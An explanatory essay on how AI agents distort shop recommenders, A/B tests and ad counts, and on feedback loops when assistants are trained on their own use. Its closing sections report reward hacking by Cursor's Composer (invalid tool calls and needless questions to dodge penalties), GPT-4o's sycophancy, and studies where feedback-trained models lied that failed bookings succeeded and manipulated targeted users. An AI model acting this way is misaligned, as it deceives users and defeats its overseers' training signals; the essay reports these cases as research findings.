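Agents in the test data can hide that a recommender is getting worse for people. Suppose it puts the right product in its top ten for 30% of people and 60% of agents, and agents make up 5% of the test cases. The overall score is 31.5%. A year later, agents are 20% of the cases, and the score for people has fallen to 28%. The overall score has risen to 34.4%, so anyone watching only that number would conclude the recommender had improved.

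The shop should report the two groups separately and keep a test set made up only of human choices. As when testing the detector, paid volunteers who shop for themselves are a safer source than visits the detector has classified as human. Some of the volunteers should be people who usually delegate their shopping to an agent.

Recommenders that serve agents need a different test from predicting the next click. Sun argues that a shop should check whether the products it returns satisfy the agent's constraints, and proposes simulated shops in which a test agent with known preferences tries to complete a whole task. Abdollahpouri and colleagues also suggest measuring regret, which is how much worse the chosen product was than the best available. They would track how often a person sharing the work with an agent overrides it, how often the person steps in, and how long the decision takes. Ruth's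 last-minute swap to a three-person tent would count as an override. Neither paper tests these measures, but most shops could start recording overrides with little extra work if they log handovers.

Agents can reverse the result of an A/B test, in which a shop randomly shows each visitor one of two versions of a page and compares the outcomes. The numbers below are invented.

| | Old page | New page |
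|---|---|---|
| People | 5,000 purchases in 100,000 visits (5.0%) | 4,500 in 100,000 (4.5%) |
| Agents | 500 in 10,000 (5.0%) | 1,500 in 10,000 (15.0%) |
| Total | 5,500 in 110,000 (5.0%) | 6,000 in 110,000 (5.5%) |

The new page sells more overall, although people buy less from it. Perhaps it lists specifications in a form that agents read easily and people find dull. The extra sales are real, so a shop that had to choose one page might reasonably choose the new one. But the total is misleading about which page people prefer. With separate results for people and agents, the shop could keep the old page for people and show declared agents the new one at the same prices.

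The shop should assign the test's page versions by account and not by visit, or Ruth's agent might compare tents on the new page before Ruth pays on the old one. It should also make sure that the new page doesn't affect how well the detector spots agents. If the new page is shorter and leaves agents less room to show unusual scrolling, more of them will pass as people on the new page than on the old one.

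Some researchers put agents into tests on purpose. *AgentA/B* (2025) describes a system that sends simulated shoppers through a website before the owner commits real traffic to a test. In a case study on Amazon, its results agreed with those of a human test, but its developers intend it to complement, not replace, testing with real users.

### Whether advertisers pay for an agent's view

The advertising industry had to decide which traffic to count before recommenders did, because advertisers often pay by the view or click. In the United States, the Interactive Advertising Bureau (IAB), a trade group, and the Media Rating Council, which accredits companies that measure ads, publish widely used rules for counting it. Current practice mostly excludes agents from ad counts, but the rules don't yet settle how to treat an agent working for a real customer.

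IAB's *Anatomy of a Video Impression* (2024) defines an ad impression as a person's exposure to an ad. The Media Rating Council's *Invalid Traffic Detection and Filtration Standards Addendum* (2020) lists non-human traffic as one reason to treat activity as invalid. It calls invalid traffic "general" if routine checks can identify it, such as checking a list of known crawlers, and "sophisticated" if detection takes deeper analysis. Accredited companies must remove known general invalid traffic from the counts advertisers pay for. Where possible, they must also exclude it from ad targeting and from the limits on how often one person sees an ad. Neither general nor sophisticated invalid traffic may receive credit for a sale. Invalid traffic isn't necessarily fraudulent, because fraud implies intent, according to the council's *MRC IVT Requirements and Processes for Pre-Bid* (2025).

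According to *Seeing Beyond the Headlines* (Azad and Waters, 2026), HUMAN Security, one of the accredited companies, classifies declared automation, "including every major agentic provider", as general invalid traffic and undeclared or deceptive automation as sophisticated invalid traffic. The council requires every accredited company to filter general invalid traffic, but for many counts it only encourages them to look for the sophisticated kind. A count that excludes declared agents may therefore still include hidden ones as people.

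The 2020 standards also don't describe agents like Ruth's very well. Their examples of automated browsing on a person's own device are infected or hijacked machines and automation that someone has an incentive to run. The Media Rating Council's *2024 IVT Interim Updates* (2024) dealt with privacy, spoofing and site- or app-level issues. In July 2026, the council's *MRC Guidance on Existing Standards for AI Use in Media Measurement* (2026) listed "human-involved" exposure through agents among the "grey-areas" that its new standards should address. *Media Rating Council sets Q1 2027 draft for first AI measurement standards* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the council plans to publish the first draft for comment in the first quarter of 2027 and a second part by the middle of the year.

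Purchases are harder to exclude because the shop is paid whether a person or an agent places the order. IAB's *The Anatomy of Outcomes in Video Advertising* (2025) defines outcomes as consumers' actions or changes in perception, and cites the council's requirement to filter out bot actions. A strict reading could exclude an agent's purchase of a tent on Ruth's orders.

The IAB's newer framework, published on November 12, 2026, does cover such sales. Rijo (2026) explains in *AI-shaped sales often get credited to search and direct, IAB warns* that it sorts sales into Human-Owned, AI-Assisted and AI-Executed by whether a person or an AI had the idea of buying, chose the product and placed the order. The framework doesn't set what percentage of the credit each party should get, and the IAB concedes that AI platforms hold much of the necessary evidence and don't yet disclose it. For a recommender,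 the most useful of the three criteria is who chose the product. Ruth chose the three-person tent over the agent's pick and paid for it, so that sale is better evidence than one where she only approved the cart.

If a shop reused the results of its ad-traffic filter for its recommender, a single "invalid" label would put Ruth's agent in the same category as a crawler, and the shop could no longer use the agent's views for the current errand or match its purchases with later returns. The acceptable amount of error also differs between the two uses. The council generally treats errors below 5% of reported activity as immaterial. If a shop applied that threshold to visits, and agents viewed 40 pages per visit while people viewed 5, it could ignore agents that accounted for almost 30% of its page views.

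## Testing for feedback loops

A few agent actions may do little harm in one month's data but a lot over a year, because of the feedback loop. In each round, the recommender ranks the tents, the ranking determines each tent's exposure (how often visitors see it), visitors act, and the shop logs their actions for the next retraining. Agents take part only in the step where visitors act, but their clicks affect what people see a month later.

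An error can persist in this cycle without growing. If a software fault counts one week's clicks on a tent twice, the tent will rank too high and may stay there, but the fault won't raise it further. If agents favor whichever tent ranks first, every round adds to that tent's lead. The two problems can look identical in the first month. The shop can fix the software fault by correcting that week's data, but the agents' effect will return after every correction.

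### Two equally good tents

Suppose people like tents A and B equally. The shop has one featured spot, and by chance A appears there in 51% of people's visits and B in 49%. People click either tent equally often when they see it, so 51% of their clicks go to A. Agents ignore the featured spot, sort the tents by popularity and take the first one, which is always A. After each round, the shop retrains on that round's clicks and features each tent in proportion to its share of them.

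If *x* is A's current share of exposure and agents make a share *a* of all clicks, A's next share is

(1 − *a*)*x* + *a*

With *a* at 0.1, A rises from 51% to 55.9% in the first round. A reaches 71% after five rounds and 83% after ten, and keeps climbing toward 100%. Without agents, A stays at 51%.

| Agents' share of clicks | A's exposure after 5 rounds | After 10 rounds | After 10 rounds, if half of people's clicks ignore the ranking |
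|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 51% | 51% | 50% |
| 2% | 56% | 60% | 52% |
| 5% | 62% | 71% | 55% |
| 10% | 71% | 83% | 59% |
| 20% | 84% | 95% | 67% |

The last column relaxes the most important assumption, that people click only on what the shop shows them. In *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026), simulated users sometimes choose from the recommender's list and sometimes on their own. If half of people's clicks came from their own searches and were split evenly between the tents, tent A would level off at 59% with 10% agents.

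Two other assumptions make the loop look worse. If a shop trained on all its past clicks instead of just the latest round, and each round added as many clicks as the original log held, A would be at only 60% after ten rounds. Agents that chose at random would pull A back toward 50%. The loop depends on agents making the same choice, so a shop should measure how much they agree as well as how many there are.

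### Dividing clicks by exposure

The shop can remove the false preference by dividing people's clicks on each tent by the number of times they saw it. Suppose A has reached 71% of exposure, so over 10,000 visits people see A 7,100 times and B 2,900 times. If they click on each tent 10% of the times they see it, A gets 710 clicks and B gets 290, which looks like a strong preference for A. But both tents have the same click rate, so a recommender that ranked by this rate would treat them as equal.

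The correction fails if agents' clicks stay in the total. If agents made 10% of all clicks, they would add 111 clicks, all on A. A's rate would rise to 11.6% while B's stayed at 10%, so the recommender would again favor A.

The shop can make this correction only if it has a record of what each visitor saw. Many logs, including Moltbook's, contain only what visitors did. The correction also gets less reliable as the loop advances, and the shop can't measure a rate at all for a tent that never appears. If B fell to 5% of exposure, it would have only 500 views, and its measured rate could easily be anywhere between 7% and 13%.

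### Earlier simulations

Before agents arrived, researchers studied loops between recommenders and people, mostly with simulated users. Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017), in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, found a simple way to tell a one-time bias from a growing one. They ran the same simulated community of 100 users in two ways, training each recommender only once or retraining it every round on all the data collected so far.

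They used the Jaccard index to measure how alike users became. It divides the number of items two users have in common by the number that either has used. If one person has clicked on tents 1, 2 and 3 and another on 2, 3 and 4, they share two of four tents, a score of 0.5. When the recommenders were trained only once, similar users became slightly more alike than they would have with ideal recommendations, but the effect faded. With repeated training, the effect kept growing for every recommender except one that recommended at random, and users got no corresponding benefit. The users who benefited least from the recommendations had generally become the most like their nearest neighbors.

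Chaney and colleagues knew how much each simulated user would enjoy each item because they had set those values. A real shop doesn't know this, so it can measure whether its customers are becoming more alike but not whether they are worse off. It can still copy their comparison between single and repeated training, which the simulation tool *T-RECS* (2021) reproduces.

In *Feedback Loop and Bias Amplification in Recommender Systems*, Mansoury, Abdollahpouri and colleagues (2020) started with about a million real movie ratings by 6,040 people. They ran three recommenders for 20 rounds, adding simulated choices to users' histories each round. All three recommended increasingly popular movies. Women made up 28% of the users, and their recorded tastes moved further from their starting point than men's did, toward the average of the mostly male population.

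The simulated users in this study chose movies by rank alone and were more likely to pick those ranked higher. Real people sometimes skip the first movie because they dislike it, which would slow the feedback loop. The results may therefore apply better to agents that favor the top of a page than to the moviegoers whose ratings the study used.

In both of these studies, people's underlying tastes stay fixed and only their recorded behavior changes. In *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019) considered what happens if recommendations change the tastes too. In their simulation, a user's interest in an item rises after a click and falls when the user sees the item and doesn't click. They call the loop degenerate if interest drifts without limit. This happened fastest when the recommender predicted the user's interests perfectly and always served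 the best match, but it eventually happened even with random recommendations.

If tastes do change this way, dividing clicks by exposure lets the shop accurately measure what people like now, but not what they would have liked without the recommender. Jiang and colleagues suggest limiting how often each item appears and continually adding new ones. They proved that interest degenerates under certain assumptions about how it changes, but didn't test whether real people's interests change that way.

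Feedback loops also affect the ratings people give. *Recommender Systems, Ground Truth, and Preference Pollution* (2022) describes two biases in ratings given after using a product. The ratings come from an unrepresentative set of people and products, and the recommendation itself can influence the score. A customer who reads "95% match for you" might rate a tent higher than she would have otherwise, and counting how often the tent appeared wouldn't remove that effect.

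### When a prediction changes the outcome

The general theory comes from *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020), which calls a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it predicts. One of the paper's examples, adapted here to a shop, shows how repeated retraining can lead to a stable prediction. Suppose people click on a tent 70% of the time when the recommender predicts 50%. Each extra percentage point in the prediction adds 0.2 points to the real rate, because the shop displays the tent more prominently. A model retrained on those clicks predicts 70%, which raises the rate to 74%. The next model predicts 74%, which raises the rate to 74.8%, and with further retraining the prediction and the rate both settle at 75%.

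At that point the prediction is correct and retraining changes nothing, so the model is performatively stable. But a higher prediction can have a smaller error. The average squared error is 0.1875 when the shop predicts 75% and 0.1833 when it predicts 83%, even though only 77% of people then click. The higher prediction makes people's behavior more uniform and so easier to predict. A shop that judged only the recommender's error after launch might reward it for steering customers.

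Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges if outcomes respond weakly enough to the model and the error measure is suitably bowl-shaped. If these conditions fail, retraining may never settle. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) shows what can happen when the response is strong. Suppose a video's quality earns it 2 minutes of viewing, and each minute the model predicts adds another 1.2 minutes because the platform promotes videos with high predictions. If the first prediction is zero, retraining raises it to 2 minutes, then 4.4, then 7.3, and it keeps growing.

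A penalty on large predictions, a form of regularization, can stop this. With a penalty of strength δ, the next prediction is

(2 + 1.2 × current prediction) / (1 + δ)

If δ is 0.5, predictions settle at 6.7 minutes. A video of half the quality settles at 3.3, so the model ranks the two correctly even though it underestimates how long people watch. Hardt uses the term "stable signal" for the part of the outcome that doesn't depend on the model, and proves that suitably regularized retraining converges toward it, however weak it is.

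The stable signal may not be a human preference. In the two-tent model, people's clicks only reflect what the shop shows them. As long as A stays ahead, the agents' clicks are the only fixed influence, so retraining converges on what the agents choose. A lower-quality item can also end up ahead if promotion helps some items more than others. Without a penalty, a video that gets 2 minutes from its quality and another 0.5 for every predicted minute settles at 4 minutes, while one that gets 1 minute from its quality and another 0.9 for every predicted minute settles at 10.

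The shop can also use Hardt's theory to measure the feedback. In the two-tent model with 10% agents, A's share rises from 51% to 55.9% and then to 60.3%. The second increase (4.41 points) is 0.9 times the first (4.9 points), so 90% of any change in exposure carries over to the next round. Subtracting 0.9 × 51% from 55.9% leaves the 10 points that the agents add. The shop can calculate both numbers after two retrainings if nothing else changes. Hardt shows that the ratio no longer isolates the feedback when conditions vary between rounds, so a holiday sale or a growing share of agents would spoil the estimate.

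### Agents that see what earlier agents chose

A loop can form even if the recommender never retrains. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (Hashemi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) adapted Music Lab, a 2006 experiment in which people chose among 48 unfamiliar songs. The original researchers divided people into separate "worlds" and showed some of them how often earlier participants in their world had downloaded each song. Small early leads could turn a song into a hit in one world but not in another.

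Hashemi and colleagues used 168,480 agents built on 13 models and gave each a persona with an age, gender, country and favorite kinds of music. Each agent saw the titles of 48 new songs, picked four, read their lyrics and decided which to recommend. For each model, 1,440 agents chose independently, and the rest were split into 16 worlds of 720 agents who could see how many recommendations each song already had. In eight of these worlds the titles were in random order, and in the other eight the most recommended came first.

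The main measure was Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares each song's share of recommendations when agents could see the counts (*p*) with its share when they chose independently (*q*). It is the sum of *p* × ln(*p*/*q*) over all songs. For two tents that independent agents choose equally often, a 50:50 split scores 0, a 71:29 split scores 0.09 and an 83:17 split scores 0.24.

Agents followed the counts much more than people had. Their average divergence was about nine times that of people when the order was random and four times when it was sorted by the counts. Reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, diverged less than other models, and GPT-5 came close to the human level in the sorted worlds. Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, diverged more than eight times as much as people did in those worlds.

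Early choices had a lasting effect. For all 13 models, the first 30 agents' recommendations in the sorted worlds predicted later popularity better than the independent choices did. In 15 of 16 worlds, people's choices had moved back toward the songs that independent listeners preferred by the second half of the experiment. Agents showed no consistent correction, and their average change in the sorted worlds was close to zero. They might have corrected themselves in a longer run.

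When no counts were visible, a song's position made little difference for most models, whereas agents in the shopping experiments had strong position biases. This suggests that the counts themselves influenced the agents. A shop that excludes every agent click from its recommender should therefore leave agents out of its public counters too, because displaying "viewed 1,200 times" with agents' views in the total could still create a loop.

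The comparison with people is rough because people heard the songs and downloaded them, while agents read the lyrics and made recommendations, and the two groups chose from different songs. The comparison among agents is stronger because agents were the subject of the study, not stand-ins for people. But all the agents in a world used the same model, and none had a real task to complete. Herding would probably be weaker with a specific request, such as "two-person tent under $200", or with a mix of models that tend to choose differently.

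### A closed-loop test of generative recommenders

A closed-loop test feeds a recommender's results back into its training. In *Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2026) used one to compare two designs. Traditional recommenders score every item and show the highest-scoring ones. Generative recommenders represent each item as a short series of codes and produce a recommendation one code at a time, roughly as a chatbot produces words. The early codes tend to mark broad groups of products, and the later ones narrow the choice.

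The researchers used Amazon histories to simulate 4,905 buyers of office products and 19,412 buyers of toys. In each of 15 rounds, a recommender showed every simulated shopper five products, a language model chose one for the shopper, and the recommender retrained. The overlap scores below are average Jaccard indexes between different shoppers' lists in the last round. The Gini coefficient measures how unevenly exposure is spread, from 0 when all products get the same amount to nearly 1 when a few get almost all of it.

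| Recommender | Type | Final overlap, office products | Final overlap, toys | Gini coefficient for toys, first to last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SASRec | Traditional | 0.223 | 0.050 | 0.598 to 0.907 |
| Mamba4Rec | Traditional | 0.138 | 0.037 | 0.569 to 0.760 |
| TIGER | Generative | 0.108 | 0.014 | 0.933 to 0.970 |
| OneRec | Generative | 0.064 | 0.057 | 0.903 to 0.916 |

Yang and colleagues conclude that generative recommenders are generally less prone to narrowing, and the office results support this. The toy results are mixed. OneRec finished with the most overlap of the four models, and both generative models finished with more concentrated exposure than either traditional model. However, the generative models' exposure was also more concentrated at the start, and its concentration grew less than that of the traditional models.

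Narrowing can also begin inside a generative model before it becomes obvious in the products the model shows. For office products, the ten most common first codes accounted for 27% of TIGER's recommendations in the first round and 87% in the last. Operators could track this share as an early warning. Larger models also seemed to narrow less. In the test on toys, the largest version of OneRec was still using 129 of its 256 possible first codes at the end, while the smallest was using 63.

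The researchers didn't check their simulated shoppers against real behavior on the same data, and they ran each setup only once. They advise against using the results to estimate how severe the problem is in real shops. The shoppers also had to choose one of the five products every time, whereas a real customer could leave. Since a language model made every choice, the experiment may better represent a shop whose customers all use the same agent than one whose customers choose for themselves.

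### A test for a working shop

A shop can avoid some of these limits by using its own visitors. It could start by setting aside a small share of human visits, perhaps 3%, and featuring a randomly chosen tent in each. Clicks in these visits show what people like when the recommender hasn't influenced which tent they see. To distinguish a 10% click rate from an 11% one, the shop needs about 15,000 views of each tent. With a million human visits a month, the 3% would provide that for two tents. A shop with thousands of products would have to group similar ones or wait longer.

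The random visits also make a fairer test set for comparing recommenders. Chaney and colleagues warn that data collected under one recommender favors similar ones.

Random exposure is mainly useful for measuring the loop and may not weaken it. In *Quantifying the Potential to Escape Filter Bubbles*, Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) replaced part of each recommendation list with random items and compared simulated users who tried to explore with users who didn't. Replacing 10% to 30% of the list did not widen the range of items the explorers saw relative to the others. The simulated users were again language models, whose choices matched those of real users about 70% of the time. They were also unusually generous: only 0.1% of their ratings were one star, compared with 5.6% of real people's. Jiang and colleagues found that random exploration can even speed up a loop by helping the recommender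 discover the items that best hold a user's attention.

The second part of the test is a control recommender that learns only from people. It needs its own group of customers, perhaps 5% of accounts, who see only its rankings and whose clicks are its only new training data. Removing agents' clicks from the main log isn't enough. In the two-tent model, once A has 71% of exposure, it also gets 71% of people's clicks, so a recommender trained on those clicks would inherit the agents' preference even with no agent actions in its training data. In the same model, A would stay at 51% in the control group while its share rose everywhere else.

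The shop can then simulate future retraining with agents making 0%, 2%, 5%, 10% and 20% of the clicks. In *EchoTrace*, a study of recommenders that use language models, Park, Lee and Lee (2026) built each round's new user history by drawing a chosen share from the recommendations and the rest from what the user really did later. If a customer made ten purchases in a month and the share was 20%, two would come from the recommendations and eight from the real record. A shop could use agents' choices in place of the recommendations.

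The simulation should run current agents on each new ranking and record what they choose, rather than just replay old agent clicks, which were responses to an old ranking. For people, it can multiply the click rates from the random visits by each tent's simulated exposure. This avoids using a language model to imitate customers, but it still assumes that their tastes don't change.

Each simulation should run in two versions, one that trains the recommender once and one that retrains it every round. If A's lead grows only with retraining, the shop has found a loop. If the lead also grows with more agents, the agents are contributing to the loop. The shop should repeat every run perhaps ten times with different random choices, since the parallel worlds in the herding experiment show how much results can differ between identical setups.

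The test should mainly measure the lists the recommender serves. *CoSimRec* (2026), which simulates coordinated attempts to push content, treats exposure in these lists as a stronger measure than simulated clicks, because clicks also depend on assumptions about how users behave. For the shop, useful measures include the top tent's share of exposure, the number of different products that appear, and the overlap between customers' lists.

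Finally, the shop should decide in advance what result would make it stop retraining on mixed data. None of these studies provides a safe limit. The shop could run two identical control groups to see how much their results differ by chance, and set the limit above that. For example, if the difference is usually less than 2 percentage points, the shop might stop when A's share of exposure is more than 5 points higher on the main site than in the control group. In the two-tent model, it would reach that limit after the second round with 10% agents, after the third with 5% and after the sixth with 2%. Detecting the slowest of these loops would take less than a week if the shop retrained every night, and half a year if it retrained monthly.

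## Training an assistant on its own use

A shop's recommender learns from what visitors do with its rankings. The feedback loop is tighter when an assistant does the work itself. It writes the code or books the hotel, the user keeps or rejects the result, and the developer trains the next version on that response. The assistant gets feedback only on what it did, so its behavior partly determines its training data. If a coding assistant never proposes a certain kind of fix, its developer doesn't learn whether people would have kept it.

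Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, has described two of these loops in unusual detail. One trained its autocomplete and the other trained its coding agent.

### Autocomplete, the simpler case

Cursor's Tab model predicts what a programmer will do next and may display a suggestion, which the programmer can accept by pressing the Tab key. It runs whenever the programmer types a character or moves the cursor, and handles over 400 million requests a day. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, explains how Cursor trained the model with reinforcement learning (RL), which makes a model more likely to repeat actions that earned a high reward.

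In their example, Cursor wants to show a suggestion only if the programmer has at least a 25% chance of accepting it. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If *p* is the chance of acceptance, the expected reward for showing the suggestion is

0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25

which is positive only when *p* is above 25%. The reward Cursor really used was more complicated and also took account of a suggestion's length.

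The training method is called a policy gradient. The model acts partly at random, and each update shifts its weights in the direction given by the average of

*R* × ∇ log π(*a* | *s*)

where π(*a* | *s*) is the probability that the model takes action *a* in situation *s*, and *R* is the reward that followed. The average has to come from the current model's own actions. Cursor therefore had to release each new version to users before it could compute the next update, and a cycle took 1.5 to 2 hours.

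The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If the number of requests stayed the same, programmers accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). Nearly all of the improvement came from showing fewer unwanted suggestions.

The same mathematics shows that a model learns slowly about suggestions it rarely makes. If the model displays a suggestion with probability π, then in the standard setup the update is proportional to π(1 − π)(*p* − 0.25). The factor π(1 − π) is 0.25 when the model shows the suggestion half the time, but only 0.0099 when it shows it 1% of the time, so learning is about 25 times slower. A model that wrongly stops making a good suggestion will therefore take a long time to recover, just as a shop learns little about demand for a tent it hardly ever displays.

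### Cursor's coding agent

Composer, Cursor's coding agent, takes a request in ordinary language, reads files, runs commands and edits the code. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes how Cursor trained it on live use. Each cycle began with software in the editor recording how users responded to the current version. Cursor collected billions of tokens (fragments of words) this way, converted the responses into rewards, and computed new weights. It then ran the new version through a set of tests, including its own CursorBench, and released it if nothing had become noticeably worse. The cycle took about five hours, so Cursor could release several versions a day.

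The speed kept the training data close to what the current model would do. With older data, Cursor would have been more likely to push a behavior past the point where it helped. Even with fresh data, the rewards were noisy, and each update needed a large batch of data to make progress.

In an A/B test of Composer 1.5, the agent's edits persisted in the code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and responses arrived 10.3% faster. Cursor did not publish the underlying rates or the margins of error. The gains are plausible and modest, but an agent can also raise its persistence rate by avoiding hard tasks. Suppose an agent makes one edit for each of 100 tasks, and users keep 90% of the edits on 80 easy tasks and 40% of the edits on 20 risky ones. Users then keep 80 edits, or 80%. If the agent declined half of the risky tasks, the rate would rise to about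 84%, but users would keep only 76 edits.

Cursor reports two cases of reward hacking during training, in which the model raised its reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage.

The first involved tool calls, the structured instructions with which Composer reads a file or runs a command. Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid call. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because discarded examples carried no penalty. To illustrate with invented numbers, if success earns 1 and failure earns −1, attempting a task with a 20% chance of success has an expected reward of −0.6. An invalid call in effect earns 0, so it is the better option on this task and on any other with less than a 50% chance of success. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as negative examples. If an invalid call also earns −1, attempting the task becomes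 the better option again.

The second case was harder to see. Part of the reward came from Composer's edits, so Composer could avoid a penalty by not writing code. It learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions. Some questions are useful, but the reward gave Composer no reason to stop asking, and without a change to the reward, the share of responses with an edit would have dropped steeply. Cursor was monitoring that share, noticed the decline, and changed the reward, but did not publish the new formula.

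Both failures came from an outcome that counted as zero. Tab also scores zero when it shows nothing, which is the right design for autocomplete because a programmer loses little without a suggestion. But someone who has asked an agent to fix a bug does lose something if the agent doesn't fix it.

One way to reduce needless questions might be to score the whole exchange, with 1 for success and −1 for failure, and subtract a small penalty, say 0.1, for the user's time if the agent asks a question. Suppose an ambiguous request has a 40% chance of success without a question and 85% with one. Asking raises the expected reward from −0.2 to 0.6. On a clear request, a question might raise the chance of success only from 90% to 92%. Asking then lowers the expected reward from 0.8 to 0.74, so the agent should start editing without asking.

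### What an acceptance shows

These rewards assume that people have judged the agent's work when they accept or keep it. But people who use coding agents often approve things without reading them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, its coding agent, approve 97% of requests to run a command but reject 39% of the plans Claude presents.

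A high approval rate would be fine if nearly all the commands were safe, so Anthropic hired 1,053 testers and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

These figures allow a rough estimate of how informative an approval is. If users approve 97% of safe commands and 86.4% of dangerous ones, an approval multiplies the odds that a command is safe by only 1.12. After 50 requests, the multiplier is 1.02, so an approval provides almost no information. A refusal multiplies the odds that the command is dangerous by about 4.5. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual, and Anthropic was making a case for replacing these requests with an automatic check. Users who allow a command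 also don't necessarily approve of its result. Still, a developer that trained on approvals as if they were considered judgments would mostly be training on users' habit of approving requests.

Often no person sees an agent's request for approval. By June 2026, half of Claude Code's active command-line users had written a rule that approves some commands in advance, and a quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips the requests. In August, Anthropic began making an automatic classifier the default approver for new sessions on several plans. Sometimes a second agent, such as an automatic reviewer, accepts the request.

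Suppose Ruth is a programmer and her coding agent proposes edit 57. An ordinary log would record all four cases below as "edit 57 accepted, Ruth's account, 14:20". The middle column lists extra fields that would distinguish the cases, and the last suggests what a developer could do with each case.

| What happened | Extra fields in the log | Use in training |
|---|---|---|
| Ruth read the change and accepted it | Actor: person; change open for 2 minutes; 3rd request of the session | Full weight |
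| Ruth accepted it without reading | Actor: person; change open for 1 second; 54th request | Little or none |
| A setting accepted it | Actor: rule; created June 3; change never displayed | None |
| A review agent accepted it | Actor: agent; its name and version; tests passed | Count as a test result |

How long a change was open is only a hint, since Ruth might have gone to make coffee. The actor field is more reliable, and the agent's developer is much better placed than a shop to fill it in, because the developer's own software applies the setting.

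A small share of automatic approvals can change what a model learns. Suppose a developer uses Tab's reward so that the agent proposes an edit only if people would keep it at least 25% of the time, and people keep only 15% of a certain kind of edit. If 12% of the responses are automatic approvals, the measured acceptance rate is 0.88 × 15% + 12%, or 25.2%. Training would then encourage edits that people reject 85% of the time.

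Cursor also measures whether an edit persists, which avoids some of this because it depends on what happens after the click. But code can also persist because nobody looks at it. *SWE-chat* (2026), a Stanford dataset of almost 18,000 coding sessions by open-source developers, found that 59% of agent-written code survived into the users' commits (the changes they save to a project's history). In 41% of sessions, agents wrote nearly all the committed code. In those sessions, survival may show only that the user accepted everything together.

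Some users also can't judge the code they keep. In *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026), 54 people built a website with either an agent that wrote the code or a chatbot that made them write it themselves. The agent's users completed the first task more accurately but scored substantially lower on questions about their own code. When they had to extend that code without the agent, they did little better than the chatbot's users. Among the agent's users, novices submitted code as accurate as the experts' but understood it less. A novice who doesn't understand a line is unlikely to delete it for being badly designed.

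Objections are better evidence than acceptances, just as a shop learns more from a returned tent than from one the customer keeps. But a developer can't rely on objections alone. If doing less is the easiest way to avoid objections, a model may learn to do less, as Composer's needless questions show.

### The GPT-4o update that users liked

Even deliberate human judgments can reward the wrong behavior. On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic, meaning too eager to please. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions.

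OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes several changes that had each looked beneficial. One was an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI believed that together the changes weakened its primary reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believed that the ratings probably made the sycophancy worse, because users sometimes favor agreeable answers.

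A small change in the weight given to user ratings can make training favor a flattering answer over an honest one. Suppose the honest answer scores 0.8 on the primary reward and 0.4 on user ratings, while the flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If ratings make up 20% of the total, the honest answer scores higher, 0.72 to 0.66. At 40%, the flattering one scores higher, 0.72 to 0.64. The two totals are equal when ratings make up about 29%.

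Before OpenAI released the update, its standard evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behavior felt slightly off, but none of OpenAI's release tests measured sycophancy, and the company released the update because users had responded well. OpenAI began a full rollback on April 28, which took about a day.

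The A/B test was unlikely to catch the problem because it relied on the same kind of user judgment that had helped cause it. OpenAI has since promised to test for sycophancy before each release and to block a launch over expert concerns even when the A/B results look good. In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That should help with advice that people later regret, but the company would have to wait longer for each reward and would not know what else had changed in the meantime.

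### Models that manipulate the users who reward them

OpenAI's account describes a release that made several changes at once, so it can't show how much the ratings contributed. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, isolated the effect by training models on user feedback and little else. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta that already had safety training. Another language model played the users and rated the answers. After each round, the researchers trained the model on the answers with especially good or especially bad ratings, then collected new conversations with it.

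The experiments used four settings, with 128,000 opening messages in all. In one, users wanted encouragement for something harmful, such as drug use, and rated the model highly if it encouraged them. In the other three, users asked for help with a booking, advice about a risky decision, or an opinion on politics. Harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds in every setting.

The booking setting is the closest to ordinary agent work. The booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users tended to give bad ratings when the model reported the error, so it learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded. Ruth would be in the same position if she rated her assistant before checking her email.

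A model can learn harmful behavior even if only a few users reward it. When 2% of users in the first setting responded well to harmful encouragement, the model learned to recognize them from how they described themselves, and it behaved properly with nearly everyone else. Suppose each user gives 1 to the answer they like and 0 to the other. A model that answers everyone responsibly averages 0.98, one that encourages everyone averages 0.02, and one that gives each group the answer it likes averages 1. The developer would see satisfaction rise by two percentage points and might take it for better personalization.

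Williams and colleagues then tried to prevent the harm. Adding safety data to the training mix did not help much, even at 75% of the total. Having another model remove harmful conversations before training worked better in some settings. In the booking setting, this filtering stopped the lies, but the model learned to talk users out of booking instead, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in that weather. This behavior is harder to detect because the question would be reasonable if the weather were the real reason. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed no change, and when 2% of users were affected, they showed no difference from the original model.

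The model's written reasoning was not much help either. It almost always justified the harmful answers as being good for the user.

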